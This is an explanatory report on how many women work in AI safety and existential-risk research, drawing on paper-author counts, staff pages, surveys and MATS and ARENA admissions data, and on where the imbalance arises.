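# Women in AI safety and existential-risk research: their numbers and their experience at the fields' events

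## What are AI safety and existential-risk research, and how do people enter them?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Existential-risk research is the academic study of dangers that could end humanity or do lasting damage on a similar scale, whether from AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. Men outnumber women in both fields. Both fields are small, and newcomers often find mentors, collaborators and first jobs at workshops, retreats and conferences, so women's experiences at these events have some effect on who ends up working in the fields.

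### Two fields and a movement

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field covers any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, which would include work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy. They also document that practitioners tend to use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* also uses a narrow definition, which covers any work, technical or not, on reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

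The choice of definition affects any count of women, because the wide definition includes AI ethics, a neighbouring community with its own conferences and people. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from major conferences and found that 83% of collaborations were within one community. Their method inflates that figure somewhat, because they sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share the keywords of any paper they write together. Even so, the two communities are separate enough that a headcount of one is a poor guide to the other.

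Existential-risk research is more clearly defined than AI safety. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) give the common definitions in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. A global catastrophic risk threatens to kill a significant fraction of all humans or to cause a significant loss of well-being worldwide. An existential risk threatens extinction or something of similar magnitude, such as a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting global dictatorship. The paper's search of a large bibliographic database found 3,437 documents that mention either term. AI is the most common topic among them, closely followed by climate change.

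The fields therefore overlap heavily but not completely. Someone who works out how to feed people after a volcanic winter studies existential risk but may have nothing to do with AI. An engineer who tests whether users can trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions works in AI safety but may never think about extinction.

Effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with one's resources, connects the two. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the movement, the idea of existential risk and AI safety drew several communities together through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Much of the money has the same origin. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, effective altruists make up a small part of global health or animal welfare work but dominate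 the AI safety ecosystem, and one funder with close ties to the movement, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.)

Effective altruism's influence on the field has probably weakened as the subject has become mainstream. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of the papers accepted at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and most of the people who wrote them probably did not enter the field through effective altruism.

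### Employers and numbers

People in AI safety mostly work for AI companies, university centres, non-profits or governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams. The university centres include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The non-profits include METR, which evaluates the most advanced models, and Redwood Research. The best-known government body is the UK's AI Security Institute.

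*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the most detailed recent count, estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's figure for 2022 was 400. McAleese listed every organisation found with the help of an AI search tool, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. More than half of the 70 technical organisations on the list have five people or fewer.

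The total of 1,100 is uncertain, though. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at a Cambridge centre credited with 25 people commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. Another commenter thought the total was too low overall, because many academics work on safety without belonging to an organisation that advertises it, and McAleese largely agreed.

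80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from one provider, BlueDot Impact, now hold full-time AI safety jobs. The estimate of 1,100 is therefore too low, unless almost the whole field took BlueDot's courses. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, puts the number working on misalignment alone (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) at "thousands rather than tens of thousands". Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose conference papers were all on the safety side, though only 1,233 of them had written more than one. The best guess seems to be a few thousand committed people and many occasional contributors.

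Nobody has published a comparable headcount for existential-risk research as a whole. Jehn and colleagues estimate that the field produces around 150 documents a year. Many of its most prolific authors come from four institutes, one of which has closed.

### The usual way in

A typical newcomer starts with an online course. BlueDot Impact, which has a staff of seven, has taught more than 7,000 people.

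The next step is to apply to a fellowship, a selective training programme of some weeks or months that pairs newcomers with established researchers. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists fellowships open to people outside the usual academic and company pipelines. Most require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning, but the application windows are short, and someone who hears of a programme late may wait months for the next round. MATS, one of the largest fellowships, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer cohort and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026).

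A successful applicant then works on a project under a mentor, who gives technical guidance and may later provide a reference. In MATS's analysis of its admissions, references from people at AI safety organisations were more closely associated with selection than any other kind. The experience of the applicants who have such references may explain this as much as the references themselves.

Events are another way in. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) is a newcomer's account of a two-day workshop that the non-profit FAR.AI held in London in March 2026. Applicants had to describe their background, their goals and the people they hoped to meet. About 15% of those who applied from the newcomer's fellowship were invited, and the fellowship had itself accepted fewer than 1% of its applicants. Attendees could look each other up in an app and book short one-to-one meetings. The newcomer began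 receiving meeting invitations before the workshop opened, and had three or four meetings a day.

Much of the benefit came from unscheduled contacts. The talks were good, according to the account, but "the conversations were where the real value was." Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who went through the newcomer's project as if reviewing a paper. Over coffee, another attendee shared a draft and suggested working together after the fellowship.

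The last step is a job, a grant for independent work or, often, another fellowship. According to 80,000 Hours, openings can draw hundreds of applicants, but few have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. Established researchers can skip most of this route, but people without a record in the field gain contacts and credentials at each stage that help them with the next.

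### Why knowing people counts for so much

Part of the explanation is that strangers are hard to vet. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a research group called Dovetail, told Transformer that someone he knows is far easier to take on than an applicant who is "literally a random person from the internet". Dovetail has five people, according to McAleese's list. One poor hire does real damage to a team that small, and it has no personnel department to vet applicants.

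The field's publishing habits add to the effect. Many researchers put their results on preprint servers or web forums, where journal prestige counts for little, so employers have fewer of the outside signals a university would use and rely more on reputation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising the study by Ahmed and colleagues, notes the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. 80,000 Hours presents this as an advantage because a good reputation spreads fast in a "densely connected" field, though a bad first impression presumably spreads fast too.

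*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports critics' charge that ties to effective altruism and related movements have fostered ideological sameness and shut out outsiders. The London newcomer, by contrast, found the community friendlier than expected and willing to talk regardless of seniority. These impressions are compatible, because the newcomer partly credited the workshop's selectivity. Everyone there had met the same standard, so strangers began with some trust in one another. An attendee mistaken for a guest or a member of staff would begin without that trust.

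In the main hubs, professional and private life overlap. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) reports that the Rationalists, a community focused on the risks of AI, regularly gather with tech figures and other like-minded people at Lighthaven, a gated complex in Berkeley. London has a shared workspace, LISA, as well as workshops like the one above. Transformer reports that in both places, especially in effective altruist and rationalist circles, some researchers only live with, date and spend time online with one another. Oxford was an early centre through the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, but there is less evidence on how far work and private life overlap there.

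Academics marry each other too, as Transformer points out, but AI safety and existential-risk research have fewer people and institutions. A housemate may sit on a hiring panel, and a researcher may turn down a dinner invitation from someone who later reviews their grant.

### How to count women, and what a count leaves out

Researchers have three ways of finding out how many women a field contains: asking people, guessing from their names, and going through staff pages.

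Self-report is the most accurate method for each individual, and the only one that reliably identifies non-binary people, provided the form offers the option. However, the people who reply may not be representative. MATS warns that its alumni survey is opt-in and skews towards engaged and successful alumni. Results can also be skewed if women and men reply at different rates. In a field of 20 women and 80 men, if 60% of the women and 40% of the men reply, the survey will show 12 women among 44 respondents, or 27%, although women make up 20% of the field. Non-binary respondents are often so few that analysts merge them with another group or leave them out to protect their privacy.

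Gender can be inferred from names for thousands of authors at once. Jehn and colleagues used a program called gender-guesser, which uses only first names. They acknowledge that it may misclassify individuals and that it leaves out non-binary identities. The resulting count therefore either includes non-binary authors as men or women or omits them.

Jehn and colleagues argue that individual mistakes do not matter here because they report only totals. That is too optimistic. Mistakes cancel out only if as many women pass for men as men for women, and in a mostly male field an equal error *rate* does not produce equal *numbers*. If *p* is the true share of women and the software gets a fraction *e* of each sex wrong, the measured share is

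*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*).

If 20 of 100 people are women and the software has an error rate of 5%, it misses one woman and counts four men as women. It therefore reports 23 women, which understates the imbalance. Real error rates also differ between languages. Many Chinese given names lose the characters that hint at gender when written in the Latin alphabet, and if the software excludes such names, the result describes only the remaining authors.

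Counting from staff pages suits a field of small organisations. The counter still has to guess people's gender, though with more information, from names, photographs and pronouns, and can identify non-binary staff only where a page gives pronouns or a biography mentions it. Coverage is a larger problem, because pages go out of date, companies seldom publish the membership of a safety team, and a non-profit's page may list its event managers beside its researchers. Including the event managers can change the result considerably, as can a single hire. In a team of five, replacing one man with a woman raises the share of women by 20 percentage points.

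Even a careful count measures the size of an imbalance without showing its cause. A low share of women among fellows could come from who applies, whom the programme selects or who accepts a place. Researchers usually need a controlled study to separate these causes. They change one thing and hold the rest fixed, for instance by sending employers identical applications under a man's name and a woman's. If the responses differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference. That finding applies only to the setting of the experiment, however, and extending it from, say, university laboratories to an AI safety workshop needs a separate argument.

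A credible personal account can show that something happens, but not how often. If a woman writes that a man at a conference dinner asked whose partner she was, her account can also preserve details no survey would ask about, such as who else was at the table and what the man said when she corrected him. People with a striking story are more likely to write one down, while others keep quiet because they need the goodwill of the people involved, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Collecting more accounts would not be enough to establish the frequency, since ten such stories would indicate a much higher rate if 50 women had attended the events than if 5,000 had.

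## How many women work in these fields?

Women probably make up 15% to 25% of researchers in AI safety and in existential-risk research. Nobody has taken a census of either field, so this range is based on one large review of academic papers, a few staff pages, a survey of about 125 people and the records of two training programmes. These sources cover different people, which explains much of the disagreement between them. For example, women are much more common among newcomers to AI safety than among the researchers who train them.

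### Authors of papers on existential risk

The largest count comes from the review by Jehn and colleagues. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, and found 3,437 documents. They linked documents that cite the same references, and a clustering program sorted the linked documents by topic. After reading titles and abstracts, they removed clusters in which "existential risk" meant something else, such as a danger to a person with an illness, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

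About 75% of the authors were male, judging by their first names. In the cluster on food security and global resilience, the figure was about 85%. The clusters on AI, on risk management and on the field's founding concepts were also heavily male. Only the clusters on pandemics and on emerging biotechnologies had nearly equal numbers of men and women.

The remaining 25% is probably too high for the field itself. Jehn and colleagues say that most of the papers on pandemics use "existential risk" as a general term for danger. Many of their authors are presumably public-health researchers who have never been to an existential-risk workshop, and excluding them would lower the share of women. Errors in guessing gender from names probably inflate the figure too. At an error rate of 5%, the true share would be about 22%.

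Women make up a larger share of researchers in academia generally than in existential-risk research. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026) reports that women account for 34% of authorships in the work that UK universities submitted for national assessment, and 38% in the research behind documented effects outside academia. The second figure ranges from a high of 57% in social work and social policy to much lower shares in the physical sciences. The comparison with existential-risk research is rough because counting authorships gives more weight to prolific authors, but a gap of about ten percentage points seems plausible.

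Jehn and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the scarcity of women in the technical disciplines the field grew out of, the male majority in science as a whole, and barriers such as biased professional networks. They took these explanations from research on other fields and did not test them on their own data. The differences between clusters are consistent with the first explanation, since an author from epidemiology has more female colleagues to write with than one from engineering.

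### The most prolific authors

None of the ten people with the most documents in the review was a woman. An earlier forum post by the review's lead author, *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* (FJehn, 2023), includes one woman among the 25. It ranks people by their number of papers in TERRA, a database that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk maintains. Software finds candidate papers for TERRA, and volunteers judge whether they are relevant.

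In the discussion below the list, FJehn called this "really, really unlikely to happen by chance". Whether it is depends on how many women the field has. If *p* is women's share of the field and each place on the list is an independent draw, the probability of at most one woman among 25 is

(1 − *p*)²⁵ + 25 × *p* × (1 − *p*)²⁴.

The first term is the chance of no women and the second is the chance of exactly one. In a field with equal numbers of women and men, the total is less than one in a million. In a field that is 25% women, it is about 0.7%, and something other than luck would almost certainly separate the top authors from everyone else. In a field that is only 17% women, it is about 6%, or one list in 17. That is still suggestive, but a field with a low share of women will sometimes produce such a list even if women face no further obstacle to reaching the top.

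The draws also aren't really independent. Prolific authors often work at the same few institutes and write papers together, so when a man makes the list, his co-authors tend to make it too. These ties make lopsided lists more common than the formula implies. The all-male top ten in the later review is even weaker evidence, because many of those ten work on food security, where only about 15% of authors are women. Ten independent draws from that group would include no women about 20% of the time.

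Several readers objected to the list. One, who had tried similar analyses, argued that a paper count mostly reflects how people format and tag their research. This reader considered the work of Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, more significant than that of many people on the list, but it had largely appeared outside academic journals. Another reader did not understand why Jess Whittlestone was missing, and FJehn found that TERRA held only one of Whittlestone's papers. A third suspected that some of the listed authors write many mediocre papers and that men may do this more than women, but nobody offered evidence.

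FJehn conceded that the list leaves out work outside classic academia and changed the post's title, which had originally described the researchers as "top". The objection is a good reason not to treat the 25 as the most influential people in the field. But it explains the shortage of women only if the database misses women more often than men. Two examples are not enough to show that, because many men also work at think tanks and funders whose reports are not published in journals.

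### Staff pages

In August 2023, another reader tried to avoid this problem by counting people on organisations' websites, which list them whether or not they publish in journals.

| Organisation and group | People | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, AI and biosecurity staff | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Rethink Priorities, AI governance team | 13 | 3 (23%) |
| Rethink Priorities, existential security team | 5 | 1 (20%) |
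| Future of Humanity Institute, research staff | 12 | 2 (17%) |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, research staff | 28 | 5 (18%) |

Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, and Rethink Priorities is a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. Of the 69 people in the five groups, 12 (17%) were women. The reader said the count was quick and might be wrong in places. Still, the share of women in each group was between 9% and 23%, and someone else in the discussion thought women made up 10% to 20% of the people they cited or had technical conversations with.

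At the Cambridge centre, 12 of the 35 full-time staff (34%) were women. Excluding the seven administrators, who were all women, the share was 5 of 28 (18%). Only five of the 12 women were therefore researchers, compared with all 23 men.

Including the centre's listed alumni brings the count to 15 women among 44 researchers, so ten of the 16 alumni must have been women. The centre may once have employed more women, women may have left sooner, or the page may list only some of the people who left, and a single count cannot show which explanation is right.

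### AI safety in 2024

Technical AI safety seems to have had even fewer women at about that time. In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also works on preventing misalignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports almost nine men for every woman, so only about 13 women took part. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of the field, the true share of women could have been from about 6% to 17%.

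AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents by posting on two web forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offering to donate $40 for each eligible response, so they were not a random sample. Researchers who never read either forum were unlikely to hear about the survey. The respondents worked for a wide range of employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and at different levels of seniority. Most were under 30, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

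As a partial check on the recruitment, a parallel AE Studio survey used the same forums to find about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. Men outnumbered women in that sample by only about two to one. The movement's own survey that year, with 2,078 respondents, had 69% men and 26% women, or about 2.6 men per woman. The forums evidently did not produce an unusually male sample of effective altruists, though leaving out the alignment researchers would have raised the share of women somewhat. Alignment researchers who use the forums could still differ from those who don't.

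MATS compared the survey with its own records. In its winter 2023–24 cohort, women made up 20% of the fellows (then called scholars) and 8% of the mentors. The survey's figure of about 10% lies between the two, as one might expect from a sample that mixed students and newcomers with heads of organisations. The records cover everyone in the programme, including people who never answer surveys, but they describe only one cohort of one fellowship.

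### Newcomers since 2024

The share of women entering through the main technical programmes now looks higher. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four cohorts, the last of them in summer 2026. It gives the gender of applicants who met the mentors' standard, a group close to the eventual fellows but not identical with them, since some people decline a place. Women were 14 of 47 in the earliest of the four cohorts, then 12 of 56, 21 of 68 and 30 of 107. Over all four they were 77 of 278, or 28%. (They were 31% of applicants in 2026.)

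Women's share ranged from 21% to 31% across the four cohorts. Cohorts of this size would vary that much by chance, so the figures do not show a trend among them. They do suggest that the share has risen since the winter of 2023–24, when it was 20%, although that was only one cohort.

ARENA, a five-week technical course at LISA in London, has similar numbers. Women made up seven of the 26 people who completed its summer 2026 course and ten of the 29 in the previous one, or 31% across the two. Applicants have to pass a coding test and an interview, and the curriculum consists mostly of building and analysing machine-learning models, so the figure does not reflect an influx of policy students. Some people may be counted in both programmes, since eight of ARENA's participants in 2026 were already doing AI safety work or fellowships.

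Women's share of effective altruism as a whole has hardly changed over the same period. In the movement's surveys, it rose from 23% in 2014 to 30% in 2018 and has stayed between 26% and 30% since. A growing number of women in the movement therefore probably does not explain the rise at MATS. Newcomers to AI safety used to be more male than effective altruists in general, but the two groups now have about the same share of women.

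These sources also give the only usable figures for people who are neither men nor women. In the movement's 2024 survey, 4% of respondents were non-binary and 0.9% preferred to describe their gender in their own words. Of the nearly 1,400 people who applied to MATS in 2026 and gave their gender, 25 were non-binary. Over the four cohorts, seven non-binary people met the mentors' standard.

A rough calculation shows how much the newcomers could have changed the field. McAleese's totals were about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If women were 10% of the original 400, nobody left, and 28% of the 700 newcomers were women, as at MATS, the field would have had 236 women in 2025, or 21%. But many recruits come from industry instead of fellowships. If only 18% of the newcomers were women, which is their share of recent US hires into technical posts of the kind AI laboratories offer,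 women would have made up 15% of the field.

Both results start from a figure of 10%, which is for technical researchers, while McAleese's totals include policy and advocacy. If the share of women is higher in policy and advocacy, the true overall share is somewhat higher too. But the calculation also assumes that female fellows find jobs as often as male fellows and stay as long.

### Technical work and governance

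Governance, the study of the laws, standards and institutions that could control AI, probably has more women than technical work, though the evidence is limited. MATS compared the research interests of 719 people who applied in 2024 and gave their gender. Interest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, skewed most towards men, while interest in governance skewed most towards women. MATS suggested that this reflects the applicants' backgrounds, since most people in software engineering and physics are men and most in the humanities are women.

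The few figures on jobs are less clear than those on the interests people list on application forms. Three of the 13 people on Rethink Priorities' governance team were women (23%), a higher share than in most of the other groups on the staff pages, but with two women instead of three it would have been 15%. In effective altruism's 2024 survey, men were more likely than women to give research as their main career strategy, and women were more likely to choose building organisations, building the community or communication. Women also chose government and policy slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance.

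Surveys that cover only technical researchers leave out nearly half of the people in McAleese's count. Asking governance staff at a few dozen organisations their gender would narrow the range of estimates more than another survey of alignment researchers would.

### Senior posts

The clearest evidence about seniority in AI safety is still the ratio of 12 men to one woman among MATS mentors in 2023–24. Mentors have influence out of proportion to their number because they also choose the fellows. MATS had about 100 mentors in 2026, but its analysis of that year's admissions reports gender only for applicants. Of the staff pages, Open Philanthropy's had the lowest share of women, and its staff presumably helped decide which projects to fund.

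Nobody appears to have published the number of women on the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The nearest substitute is data on "members of technical staff", which Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) describes as a common title at AI laboratories for people who combine advanced research with engineering. The title covers people who make models more capable as well as those who work on safety.

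Women made up 18% of people hired into these posts in the United States in 2025, according to LinkedIn data compiled in WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes the figure slightly inaccurately, as the share of all these posts held by women. Among everyone with the title, women's share fell from 23% in 2021 to 19% in May 2026. The laboratories grew enormously in those years, so the number of women may well have increased.

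Women become scarcer towards the top of AI companies. A LinkedIn study of 27 countries, reported by CIO Dive, found that women hold 13% of the most senior executive posts in AI at AI companies. Across all companies, women were 31% of AI leaders at director level and above, and 39% of leaders in general. The drop from 31% to 13% reflects a difference in employer as well as rank, because the 13% covers only AI companies.

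Women also hold only 15% of the board seats at private AI companies in California, and more than 40% of those companies have no women on the board, according to Fortune (2025). Women make up 9% of directors at companies with $50 million to $99 million in funding, and 19% at those with more than $100 million. These directors and executives may not work on safety themselves, but they help decide how much safety work their companies do.

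### AI research as a whole

Estimates of women's share of the AI workforce range from 12% to 34%, mostly because they differ in who they count. The highest is from the Stanford AI Index 2026. According to WomenTech Network, the index found that women make up 34% of American AI professionals on LinkedIn and 30% of British ones. It counts anyone whose profile shows AI skills or an AI job, such as a data analyst at a bank. On a narrower LinkedIn measure of people with AI engineering skills, women's share averaged 27% across countries in 2023, up from 25% in 2016, according to the OECD.

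Women make up 30% of the AI workforce but hold only 16% of research positions, according to UN Women figures reported in Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UN Women Warns Gender Gap in AI is Hardwiring Bias into Tech* (2026). In the United States, women received 51 of the 295 research doctorates in AI awarded in 2024, or 17%. An older UNESCO estimate that still circulates puts women at 12% of AI researchers worldwide.

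The most detailed study of established AI researchers, *Voices of Her* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2023), examined about 78,000 scholars with at least 100 citations. Women made up 18% of those whose gender could be classified. The share was 27% in natural language processing, 16% in computer vision and 13% in robotics.

They classified a first name only if it belonged to one gender more than 95% of the time, and corrected mistakes using an earlier hand-checked list. This left half of the scholars unclassified, including many with Chinese or Indian names. If women were 12% of the unclassified half, the overall share would be 15%, and if they were 24%, it would be 21%. Both figures are close to the share of women among recent doctorates.

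AI safety can now be compared with AI in general at three stages of a career.

| Stage | AI safety | AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 28% of those who met the mentors' standard at MATS; 31% in two ARENA courses | 17% of US AI doctorates in 2024; 26% of US hires into AI roles in 2025, according to Axios |
| Working researchers | About 10% in AE Studio's 2024 survey | 18% of established scholars in the data of Ding and colleagues; 19% of members of technical staff in 2026, according to WomenTech Network |
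| Senior people | 8% of MATS mentors in 2023–24 | 13% of top AI executives at AI companies, according to CIO Dive |

Women make up at least as large a share of newcomers to AI safety as of newcomers to AI in general. Comparing MATS fellows with new AI PhDs is slightly imperfect, because MATS doesn't require a doctorate and has policy tracks as well as technical ones. But ARENA's courses are all technical, and their share of women is no lower.

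Alignment research in 2024 was probably more male than AI research as a whole. The uncertainty range for women's share in AE Studio's survey tops out at about 17%, just below the 18% that Ding and colleagues found across AI research, though recruitment through forums could account for part of the difference. AI safety also looks more male at senior levels, but that comparison is much weaker because it compares mentors, who are usually working researchers, with executives, who are not.

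### The contrast with AI ethics

AI ethics has considerably more women than the rest of AI research. The best recent evidence comes from natural language processing. For *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, Tint (2026) searched the field's main archive of papers for 15 topics and took the search engine's 50 top-ranked authors for each. Three of the topics, "fairness", "bias" and "ethics", represented ethics research. The other 12 included machine translation, speech recognition and question answering.

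Women averaged 34% of the top authors on the three ethics topics and 18% on the others. With 150 authors in one group and 600 in the other, a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Tint also identified gender from pronouns in biographies, personal websites and news articles rather than guessing from names, and did so for all but one person. The choice of authors is the weak point, because it relied on a search engine's relevance ranking, which favours people who used a keyword often and recently. Nobody knows whether the ranking also favours either gender.

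Tint's 18% is also well below the 27% that Ding and colleagues found for language processing. Ding and colleagues included everyone with 100 citations and a classifiable name, while Tint looked only at the most prominent active authors on each topic. The share of men seems to rise with prominence here, as it does in existential-risk research.

Tint did not include a topic for AI safety, so the comparison with safety researchers remains indirect. Roytburg and Miller sorted 20,690 conference-paper authors by how much of their work concerns safety and how much concerns ethics, but did not record gender. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and only 609 that mixed the two. The share of women could therefore depend on whether AI safety is defined to include ethics. If 20% of safety authors and 34% of ethics authors are women, and the two groups are about equally large,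 then counting both would give 27% women, although the share among people working on catastrophic risks would still be 20%.

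## At what stage does the imbalance arise, and why?

Most of the imbalance in AI safety seems to arise before anyone applies. MATS is the only programme with detailed public figures. Over the four cohorts up to summer 2026, women were 29% of the applicants who gave a gender and 28% of those who met the mentors' standard. The main causes therefore probably lie in what people study, whether they hear of the field and whether they decide to apply. There is much less evidence about who stays in the field and who advances, and nobody appears to have published comparable figures for existential-risk research at any stage.

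### Selection at MATS

The figures come from an unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions, dated 10 May 2026 and published on a separate website. The analysis evidently comes from inside MATS, because it uses internal application records, recommends changes to the next round and names the person who, according to MATS's staff page, runs the application process.

| Cohort | Women among applicants who gave a gender | Women who met the standard | Men who met the standard |
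|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 126 of 517 (24%) | 11.1% (6.7–17.8%) | 8.2% (5.9–11.4%) |
| 8.0 | 228 of 845 (27%) | 5.3% (3.0–9.0%) | 7.0% (5.2–9.4%) |
| 9.0 | 205 of 700 (29%) | 10.2% (6.8–15.2%) | 9.3% (7.0–12.2%) |
| 10.0 | 430 of 1,373 (31%) | 7.0% (4.9–9.8%) | 8.3% (6.7–10.2%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the underlying rates compatible with each count. They are wide because few people get in. In cohort 7.0, 14 women got in, a rate of 11.1%. If four fewer had got in, the women's rate would have been below the men's.

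MATS concludes from the overlapping intervals that women and men had broadly comparable outcomes. Overlap is a weak test, because two intervals can overlap even when the groups differ. Pooling the four cohorts is a better test. Across them, 77 of 989 women (7.8%) and 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) met the standard. If women had passed at the men's rate, about four more would have met it.

The 95% interval for the pooled difference runs from 2.4 percentage points in men's favour to 1.6 in women's. In relative terms, women's chances could have been anywhere from a quarter lower than men's to almost a quarter higher. The data therefore rule out a process that halves women's chances, but not a moderate bias in either direction. The true uncertainty is a little larger, because the pooled totals count some returning applicants more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*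 reports that about 26% of the applicants to cohort 10.0 had applied before.

For cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, MATS had no direct record of who met the mentors' standard, so it used a proxy. The proxy makes little difference to the result, since 8.0% of women and 8.6% of men met the standard in the two later cohorts, which have the direct record.

Missing answers are a bigger problem. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 5,838 completed applications for the four cohorts, but only 3,435 of them appear in the gender figures. If strong female applicants were more likely than strong male ones to leave the gender question blank, for example because they expected bias, the figures would understate women's success.

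Cohort 10.0 was also the first in which MATS reviewed all applications centrally and hid some details, including gender, from reviewers. Previously each research stream, led by one or more mentors, reviewed its own applicants, with some central review added in 9.0. Women's pass rate went from slightly above men's in 9.0 to slightly below it in 10.0, whereas hiding gender should have helped women if reviewers had been marking them down. But chance could easily produce a change that small, and MATS also changed its scoring in 10.0. The blinding was only partial, too, because mentors still saw references, which usually include "he" or "she", before they ranked applicants.

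### What equal pass rates can hide

Selection has several steps, so the final rates for men and women could be equal even if the scoring of applications favoured one gender and the mentors favoured the other. In cohort 10.0, a language model screened 2,203 applicants and passed 1,991, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Scores that a language model gave against written criteria then reduced them to 804. Mentors ranked 189 of these, and 126 received offers. MATS has not published a breakdown by gender for any of these steps.

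Applicants who chose the empirical track were also more likely to receive an offer (about 6.4%) than those who chose policy and strategy (3.8%), though applicants could choose more than one track. Women who applied to MATS in 2024 leaned towards governance. If that was still true in 2026, equal overall offer rates for women and men would probably mean that women did better than men within each track.

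*Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy* (Ceci and Williams, 2026) describes a famous case of this effect. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate schools and 35% of the women. The gap arose because women applied more often to programmes that rejected most people. Within programmes, there was a small bias in women's favour.

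Pass rates also depend on how strong the applicants are. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and women tend to apply only when they are confident of getting in. If 12 of the women and 8 of the men deserve a place, and the programme takes 8 of each, the pass rates are equal even though four deserving women were rejected. Pass rates could also mislead in the opposite direction if outreach to women brought in more weak applications.

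MATS could check whether it holds women to a higher standard at admission by comparing the scores mentors give to fellows' work. If the women score higher than the men, it probably does. MATS has not published these scores by gender. The check would be imperfect, since mentors who underrate women at admission may also underrate their work. MATS found that mentors' scores for different qualities mostly reflect a single overall impression.

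A selection rule can also put women at a disadvantage even when reviewers don't know applicants' gender. On the empirical track, MATS multiplies the score for research skills by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is in a distant field. Research skills count for half of the total, so the rule can lower an applicant's total by up to a fifth of the maximum score. The rule may well be sensible, but it disadvantages any group whose members come from distant fields more often than other applicants do.

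MATS's coding test is harder to defend. In three cohorts, applicants who did well on it were more likely to get in, but the scores of those admitted had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of their work. That relation would look weak in any case, because most of those admitted had done well on the test. Nobody has reported whether men score higher on it, but if they do, the test has reduced the number of women admitted without producing better fellows.

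### Few women in the feeder disciplines

The most obvious explanation for the imbalance among applicants is that AI safety recruits from subjects few women study. MATS's 31% is between women's share of recent US doctorates in AI (17%) and their share of American AI professionals by the broadest count (34%), so the fellowship now attracts about the proportion of women you would expect from the fields it recruits from.

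This has probably become true only recently. For the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS had 4.6 male applicants for every woman, so women made up 18% of the pool. Between cohorts 7.0 and 10.0, the number of female applicants more than tripled while the number of men grew 2.4 times, which raised women's share from 24% to 31%. Chance is unlikely to explain this rise. A change in who answers the gender question might explain some of it, but about 60% of applicants answered in both cohorts. MATS says it cannot tell whether its own efforts or changes in the wider pool are responsible.

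The feeder disciplines can thus account for most of the difference between 31% and half. They explain less well why women were only about 10% of alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey. Employers also have some choice about which disciplines they recruit from, since governance work can draw on law and political science as well as computing.

There is no direct evidence on who hears about AI safety. Women make up a similar share of MATS applicants and of effective altruists. This may be because women are already scarce in the places where people learn about AI safety, but recruitment from technical degrees would produce a similar figure. A survey asking computer science students whether they had heard of AI safety, and whether they had considered working in it, would help distinguish these explanations.

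The number of qualified women who consider applying and decide against it is also unknown. In other sciences it has been large. Ceci and Williams cite US data from 2010 in which women earned 45% of doctorates in biology but made up only 26% of applicants for tenure-track posts, the jobs that lead to a permanent professorship. In chemistry the figures were 32% and 18%. The gap in biology may have narrowed since then. In a recent survey, *An updated and expanded characterization of the biological sciences academic job market*, women and men on the market had sent similar numbers of applications, though the survey leaves out people who never applied.

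### Different research interests

Differences in interests explain which areas of AI safety women work in better than they explain why so few women work in the field. Women's interests lean towards governance, so programmes would presumably admit more women if they offered more governance places. In cohort 10.0, 107 of the 126 people with offers had chosen the empirical track, and only 17 had chosen policy and strategy.

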